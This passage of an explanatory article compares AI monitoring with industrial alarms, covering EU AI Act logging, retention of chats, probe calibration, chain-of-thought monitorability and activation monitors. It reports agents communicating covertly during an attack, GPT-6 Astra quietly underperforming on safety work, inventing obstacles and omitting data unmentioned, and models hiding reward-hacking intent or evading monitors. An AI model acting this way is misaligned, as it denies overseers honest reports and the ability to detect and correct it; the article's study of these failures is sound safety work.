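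Hashes cannot detect false tool results, so the operator needs outside evidence, such as the network logs that OpenAI now compares with some transcripts, or a list of commands kept by the machine that hosts the container.

On 5 July, before OpenAI knew there was an incident to investigate, staff took an earlier, compromised Artifactory deployment offline and rebuilt the service. The rebuild cleared the first message board, and OpenAI would have lost part of the incident's history if staff had not preserved the old deployment's storage. OpenAI later dated the first file an agent had written there to 20 April, 90 days before the alert that led it to discover the attack.

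The records also contained early warnings. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen agents using a message board. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to the agents' activity in Artifactory, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop.

After the attack, OpenAI ran newer monitors over millions of records from training and tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), serious forms of unauthorised communication had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model. As with the replay, OpenAI had the benefit of hindsight when it ran these monitors.

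### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). High-risk systems include many used in hiring, education, migration and lending. The logs must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and support monitoring by the provider and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

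Article 12 of the EU AI Act leaves most of the details of logging open. It is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as software that searches for a face in a database. Logs from these systems must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. Article 12 doesn't mention activations or probe scores.

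Article 19 of the EU AI Act, reproduced by activeMind.legal, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers. Article 72 requires providers to monitor their systems after sale by collecting and reviewing experience from use to find out whether anything needs correcting.

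A lender that deletes its logs after six months would no longer have them when it learned, years later, which borrowers had defaulted. The six-month minimum applies alongside the duty to choose a suitable period, so a lender that relies on late outcomes has a reason to keep its logs longer. Financial firms also keep these logs as part of their records under financial services law, which may set other periods.

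IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, finds that most medium-sized companies have retention policies. But these companies often lack proof that the policies cover the AI systems concerned and that someone knows how to retrieve the logs.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them shortly before that date. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* by the law firm White & Case. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, and those built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

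The EU may also limit the logging duties in Articles 12 and 19 for some of these products if other product law gives equivalent protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which products and duties this covers, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

The Act would probably not have required OpenAI to log the July tests. It excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. OpenAI ran the tests internally, mostly on a model it did not intend to release.

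The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are preparing a standard, ISO/IEC 24970, that could fill in some of the details Article 12 leaves open. It sets requirements for logging events in AI systems and describes how to structure the information. Voting on an earlier draft closed on 11 February 2026, according to ISS's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, and StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* now lists a final draft. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* gave 14 June 2027 as the planned publication date for the European version, which would leave companies less than six months to apply it before the December deadline.

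### How long to keep people's conversations

Privacy limits how long a provider can keep conversations far more than storage does, since six months of text from the example service would fit on a single hard drive. People ask chatbots about their health, marriages and legal problems, and a long archive exposes them to leaks, curious employees and courts.

In May 2025, a judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times was suing the company for copyright infringement, and the deleted conversations might have contained evidence. OpenAI normally erased chats within 30 days of a user deleting them, and it objected that the order forced it to break its promises to users. It stopped having to preserve new conversations in September 2025, but it still had to keep those it had already set aside.

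The order did not cover business customers with zero-retention contracts, under which OpenAI does not store their inputs and outputs after processing a request. A probe can still score such a request while the model runs, and software can block the answer. But the provider can't later have a person review the exchange, test a new monitor on it or recompute its activations. If something goes wrong, investigators depend on whatever records the customer kept.

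Providers can also set different retention periods for different records. Anthropic's stated policy in 2025 was to keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years and safety classifier scores for up to seven. Scores reveal less than conversations, although a high self-harm score linked to a named account is still sensitive. Once the text is deleted, nobody can check whether its score was right. Scores from different versions of a classifier may not be comparable, so a seven-year series could reflect changes in the classifier rather than changes in use.

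Companies often discover incidents more than 30 days after they happen, so deleting everything after 30 days would protect users best but lose records needed to investigate. Anthropic took 72 days to discover its model's false tip to the police, and OpenAI's timeline of the July attack begins 90 days before the alert. OpenAI's records came from its own training and tests, so it could keep them for years with little effect on customers' privacy. For customers' conversations, a provider could delete most text early and keep flagged cases and a small random sample for longer, with strict limits on who may read them.

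An archive of activations needs the same privacy protection as the conversations, because researchers have reconstructed input text from a model's activations.

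## Where the comparison with a plant holds and where it fails

The reactor's alarm at 90 °C works because temperature has a fixed definition, technicians can check the thermometer against a bath of known temperature, the chemistry determines the temperature at which harm begins, and the mixture heats up the same way whether or not anyone measures it. Each of these conditions holds only partly for a learned system. But developers can do things with a model that engineers can't do with a reactor, such as reproduce the same failure under identical conditions.

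### What a reading means

Temperature is defined independently of any particular thermometer, so thermometers from two manufacturers should give the same reading. A deception probe measures whatever separated the positive examples from the negative ones in its training set, rather than an independently defined quantity. If one team labels a lie told in a role-play as deception and another team doesn't, their probes will give different results on fiction even though both are called deception probes.

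Single activations are even less like sensors. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* gives a simplified example in which neurons 1 and 2 together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". An alarm on neuron 1 alone would go off for both cats and chairs, so nobody can label the neurons one by one like gauges in a control room. Using combinations lets a network represent far more concepts than it has neurons, since 10,000 neurons form about 50 million pairs.

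Researchers can test what a signal means by changing it. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o trained to give wrong advice on car maintenance. When a user asked it for ways to make money quickly, it suggested robbing a bank. Using a sparse autoencoder, OpenAI found directions in the activations that became more active in versions that misbehaved like this. The model behaved worse when OpenAI strengthened one of these directions and better when OpenAI weakened it.

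This is better evidence than a correlation because it shows that the direction affects what the model does. But the researchers chose the name "misaligned persona". The model learned the direction from text that describes bad behaviour, so the direction might also be active when a well-behaved model summarises a crime novel.

### Calibration after an update

Plant technicians recalibrate a thermometer because it changes with age. A probe's weights stay the same, but the model it reads changes with every update.

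In the earlier example, a probe with weights (2, −1, 0.5) and constant −1 gave a score of 0.95 to a token with activations (2.0, 0.2, 0.4). Suppose the developer then fine-tunes the model (trains it further on a smaller set of examples), and the same token in the same text now produces activations (1.3, 0.5, 0.4). The score drops to 0.79, just below the threshold of 0.8.

Replacing the model is worse, because a newly trained model has its own arrangement of neurons and its developer has to train new probes. Two networks can compute the same outputs with their neurons in a different order. If the new model produces (0.2, 0.4, 2.0) for the token, the old probe outputs 0.50, which is uninformative.

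OpenAI's work on GPT-4o gives indirect evidence that some signals survive moderate changes to the weights, since the directions it found in the activations remained informative in several fine-tuned versions. But the experiment looked for differences between versions and did not measure a fixed probe's error rates before and after an update. A higher reading after fine-tuning could mean that the model behaves worse or that the update has shifted the baseline. OpenAI could tell which because it also tested the models' behaviour.

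Restoring the false-positive rate after an update is fairly simple. The developer runs the same 100,000 harmless exchanges through the new version and adjusts the threshold until the probe again flags 100 of them. Recall is harder to restore, and how much harder depends on what the probe detects. If it detects requests for help with weapons, the developer can reuse old requests, because the harm is in the request. But if it detects deception by the model, the old examples show a different model deceiving. Running them through the new model produces the activations of a model reading about deception, which may differ from those of a model deceiving someone. The developer therefore needs examples of the new model deceiving, which are scarce if the model is well behaved.

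### Limits without physics

Plant engineers calculate an alarm limit as A ≤ T − r·t − e, where T is the interlock limit, r the fastest credible rise, t the time needed to respond and e the sensor error. For a probe's score, e is the easiest term to determine, because software reads the activations directly. But no theory gives a value of T at which a score becomes dangerous, and r has no useful upper bound. In the worked example of a four-token text, the score rose from 0.27 to 0.95 from one token to the next, so responders cannot count on even minutes of warning.

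Developers therefore set limits from statistics instead of T. They put the threshold above 99.9% of harmless scores or, for the clamp on the Assistant Axis, at the 25th percentile of a mixed collection of answers. These limits mark what is unusual. The equivalent in the reactor would have been to set the alarm at 83 °C, the top of the normal range, without considering when the mixture decomposes.

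An operator can estimate the risk of harm by checking how past cases turned out. If 12 of 1,000 cases with scores between 0.8 and 0.9 led to harm, a score in that range implies a risk of about 1.2%. The estimate applies only to similar traffic and the same version of the model.

The plant method works better for limits on what an agent can reach. One such limit, a ban on outside connections, made the September 2026 alarm easy to interpret.

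### What a monitor was built to find

A monitor for AI agents can fail to measure what its operators need to know, like the valve lamp at Three Mile Island.

In August 2026, researchers at OpenAI noticed that GPT-6 Astra was doing poor work on their safety projects. It added unnecessary prerequisites, abandoned solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself. A project to evaluate sabotage by models was stuck for days until the researcher switched to another model. *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes a case in which a researcher asked for data that included a grading model's reasoning. Astra left the reasoning out and decided not to mention the omission.

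OpenAI's monitors did not flag most of the sessions that first worried its researchers. According to the company's account, which thezvi quotes, the chain of thought in most of them contained no obvious decision to do less.

To test the suspicion, OpenAI built pairs of programming tasks with the same technical content. It changed only the names, comments and documentation, so that one task in each pair looked like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist when the task looked like safety research and about 16% when it looked like capabilities research. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

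Nobody could have seen this gap in a single session, because Astra left most of the items undone under either description, and poor results could also have meant that the task was hard. If the items were independent, OpenAI would need about 500 of them under each description for an 80% chance of detecting such a gap at the 5% significance level. It would need more in practice, because items from the same task tend to fail together.

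OpenAI then removed sessions in steps to see where the gap came from:

| Sessions included | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All | 6 |
| Without explicit refusals | 5 |
| Also without a written decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also without any written ethical doubt | 0.75 |

The written reasoning contained a clue, but a much weaker one than the monitors looked for. A brief doubt was associated with poor work even when the model wrote down no decision to hold back. The sessions with doubts may also have had the most sensitive tasks, so the last row doesn't prove that the doubts caused the poor work.

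A monitor that flagged every ethical doubt would not be a very useful alarm. In employees' everyday use of Codex, 7.9% of Astra's chains of thought on safety tasks contained a doubt, compared with 2.9% on capabilities tasks. Astra wrote down a decision to withhold help without telling the user in 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of capabilities requests. Even if all of those cases contained a doubt, they would make up only about 3% of the flags on safety work. OpenAI thinks the true rate on safety requests may be higher than 0.25%, because the experiment found underperformance that the model never put into words.

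OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically trying to hide its abilities or obstruct safety research. Telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by 50%, which fits OpenAI's simplest explanation, that Astra was too cautious about work such as training models to evade monitors. Critics answer that a model with an objection should state it. The motive made little practical difference to the researchers whose project stalled, because they could have concluded that a workable method had failed.

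### When training changes the signal

Operators can act on a reactor's temperature without making it harder to monitor, but training that rewards or penalises what a model writes in its reasoning can make that reasoning harder to monitor.

Suppose a programming task gives a reward of 1 for passing its tests, and honest attempts pass one time in five. A model that cheats passes every time but loses 0.5 if a monitor finds the plan in its chain of thought. The average reward is 0.2 for honest attempts, 0.5 for cheating with a written plan, and 1 for cheating without one. Raising the penalty to 0.9 would make cheating with a written plan less rewarding than honest attempts, but cheating without one would still get the highest reward. Training reinforces whatever gets the most reward, so the penalty can stop the model from writing down its plan without stopping the cheating.

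OpenAI saw this happen in an experiment it published in March 2025. Its reasoning models often stated their intentions plainly in their chain of thought, with phrases such as "Let's hack", and a second language model reading it could flag them. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising such thoughts did not stop most of the misbehaviour and led models to hide their intent. The company advised developers not to put strong pressure on the chain of thought. Developers who wanted to show users a presentable version could have a separate model summarise it.

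OpenAI has since kept a policy against grading the chain of thought in training, and it leaves a sample's reward unchanged when a monitor flags it. However, an automated check found that some training runs had accidentally graded the chain of thought, affecting released models including GPT-5.4 Thinking and several Instant and mini models. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* found no clear loss of monitorability, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. The accident suggests that a small amount of such grading does not necessarily make the chain of thought useless for monitoring, but it does not establish how much is safe.

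Leaving rewards unchanged also doesn't protect against a faulty grader. During Astra's reinforcement learning, the gap between safety and capabilities tasks grew from almost nothing to 6 points. IT之家 reports that in certain tests one grader scored quietly reduced help above both open refusal and complete work. OpenAI could not establish that this grader caused the behaviour. If it did, training reinforced behaviour that the monitors were not flagging, so a rule about flagged samples would have made no difference.

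Developers also exert a weaker pressure when they stop runs with many flags and continue runs with few. This selects for models that raise few flags, either because they behave well or because their misconduct is hard to detect.

Goodfire deliberately trains on internal signals. Booth, in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, describes a test from November 2026 in which models solved mathematics puzzles with access to a file of answers they had been told not to open. Under ordinary training, they learned to open the file almost every time. Goodfire used a probe's signal to reward models for how they reached an answer as well as for the answer, and says that this sharply reduced cheating. The models were about 1/300th the size of the largest ones. If the method works on large models, it could prevent misconduct that an alarm would only detect. But a low score from a probe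 used in training is weak evidence of good behaviour afterwards, because training has pushed that score down. The developer would need a check that played no part in training.

A model can also react to monitoring without further training. When OpenAI told Astra that its chain of thought was being monitored, Astra sometimes wrote much less reasoning, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. Some successful simulated attacks at the highest reasoning settings contained tool calls but no written reasoning.

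### What is easier than in a plant

A thermometer measures one point in a tank, with some delay and an error of perhaps a degree. Software can copy every activation at every layer of a model, and each copy is the number the model used in its next calculation. Errors can arise only in interpreting those numbers, although probes on the same model can still miss the same problems.

An operator can also rerun a recorded case if it has kept everything the rerun needs. Investigators can then change one tool result, run the agent a hundred times with the change and a hundred times without it, and compare how often it breaks the rules. After a plant explosion, investigators have only one sequence of events and have to infer what would have happened if a valve had opened.

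OpenAI used this freedom in its study of Astra. The paired tasks differed only in their wording, which made the comparison close to a controlled experiment. OpenAI also calculated how training on one dataset had changed the weights, then subtracted that change from the finished model. The gap between safety and capabilities tasks disappeared. This suggests that the dataset was part of the cause, but subtracting weights is not a normal step in training, and further experiments did not show that the dataset alone explained the behaviour.

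Replays cost far less than an accident and can run to the end without hurting anyone. They can use an exact copy of the deployed model's weights, while a plant simulator only approximates the plant. The model's surroundings are harder to copy. If a replayed agent sends a new command to a server, it may get a recorded answer that differs from what the real server would have returned.

### The case for reading the text

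People disagree about which signal an operator should rely on, given how much a model can do unobserved. OpenAI has long defended relying on the chain of thought, which it already uses to detect reward hacking and other misbehaviour.

*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a property of an agent's behaviour from a signal such as its chain of thought. This doesn't require a complete record of the model's computation. If a model skips the step 2 × 2 = 4 in a long multiplication, a monitor that can fill in the answer can still follow the working. Monitorability fails if the relevant information is missing or if the monitor can't interpret it.

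Their score, g-mean², is based on the product of recall and the share of harmless cases the monitor doesn't flag. A monitor with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5% would get 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. One that flags everything gets 0, and one that flags half of all cases at random gets 0.25.

Some of the tests change one thing in a problem, for example by adding a hint that points to a wrong answer. The researchers collect 30 answers with the hint and 30 without, and subtract one rate from the other to find the hint's effect. If the hint does nothing, chance will still produce an apparent effect in roughly half of the problems, and the monitor will get a poor score for missing this apparent effect.

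Guan and colleagues therefore use 18 answers of each kind, with and without the hint, to decide whether a problem shows a real effect, and the other 12 to score the monitor. A problem qualifies if the effect is at least 1.96 times its standard error. If the wrong answer appears in 3 of 18 cases without the hint and 11 of 18 with it, the difference is 44 percentage points and the standard error is about 14, so the problem qualifies. If it appears in only 6 of 18 cases with the hint, the difference is 17 points and the problem does not qualify.

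This correction removed an apparent decline in monitorability. In one long training run, a test of sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) had seemed to show the chain of thought becoming less informative. After the correction, fewer than 10% of the problems qualified from about step 600 onward. The model had mostly stopped responding to the hints, so there was little sandbagging left to detect.

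Later declines are harder to attribute to noise. OpenAI gave its models more than 13,000 tasks with instructions to alter their reasoning. When the chain of thought was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 Thinking complied in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%. Controlling its reasoning on request is different from hiding something unasked, but a model needs that control to hide things well.

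When told to evade monitoring in tests, Astra could underperform undetected and sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. According to the publication Transformer, OpenAI concedes in its system card that it would probably fail to catch covert sandbagging, and that a misaligned model could in principle distort the monitorability tests themselves. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi reports that the later GPT-6.2 Astra is even better at evading chain-of-thought monitors in some tests, though monitors that read both the reasoning and the actions can still catch some attempts at sabotage or escape.

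The remaining argument for monitoring written reasoning is that difficult plans take many steps, and models still write many of those steps down. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides a second meaning inside ordinary-looking reasoning, and infers that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This protection weakens as models become able to do harder tasks without writing out their steps.

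### The case for reading activations

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from a long-term effort to understand networks completely to work that could help with safety within about 18 months. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey argues that as models do more of their reasoning outside the text, developers need to improve, test and deploy monitors that read activations directly. The team also uses activations to investigate incidents, often to find out what a model was responding to when it acted.

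The result for Mythos 5.2 shows that text monitors could lose the evidence they rely on. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders offer some support for the idea that activation monitors can recover it. In these autoencoders, one network describes a list of activations in English, and a second network tries to rebuild the activations from that description. Both networks are trained to make the rebuilt activations close to the originals.

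Anthropic used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In one test, the model was told that an engineer planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It refused to blackmail him, giving ethical reasons, and didn't write that the situation might be a test, but the descriptions of its activations included "safety evaluation context". The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that in ten of 16 evaluations, the descriptions indicated awareness of a test more than 5% of the time, while in most of them the written reasoning almost never mentioned it.

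This matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better during the test than in use. But training rewards accurate reconstruction, and a description can improve reconstruction without accurately describing what the model computed. The 5% figure also needs to be compared with the rate in ordinary conversations. If the descriptions mentioned tests in 4% of those, most of the apparent awareness would be noise.

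Sceptics accept that activations contain information but question whether a monitor gains anything by using it. In the study of high-stakes conversations, a text monitor with 8 billion weights did at least as well as the probes. OpenAI also favours text where the stakes are highest. NDTV Profit reports that the company's most advanced training runs and internal Codex traffic skip the probes. The probes save computing power elsewhere, which is a good reason to use them but not the reason Lindsey gives.

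Some interpretability researchers have adopted a similar standard. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team gave up on reverse-engineering whole networks and now chooses practical problems on which it can measure progress.

A fair test would compare a good text monitor with the same monitor plus a probe, at the same false-positive rate. If that rate were allowed to rise, almost any addition would look useful. Suppose the text monitor catches 800 of 1,000 harmful sessions. Flagging a random 5% of the sessions it passed would catch about 10 more harmful ones, but would also flag 5% of the harmless ones. If a probe raised the total caught to 850 with no extra false flags, it would have found harmful sessions that the text monitor could not.

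It is hard to know which sessions are harmful when the text doesn't show it. Astra's underperformance is a possible test case, because OpenAI established it by experiment and OpenAI's monitors had mostly missed it. Both camps can cite the case for now, because Astra wrote its doubts in the chain of thought but usually not its decision to do less. The experiment shows only that Astra did worse on average in sessions framed as safety research, so someone would still have to work out in which of those sessions it had held back before using them to score a probe.
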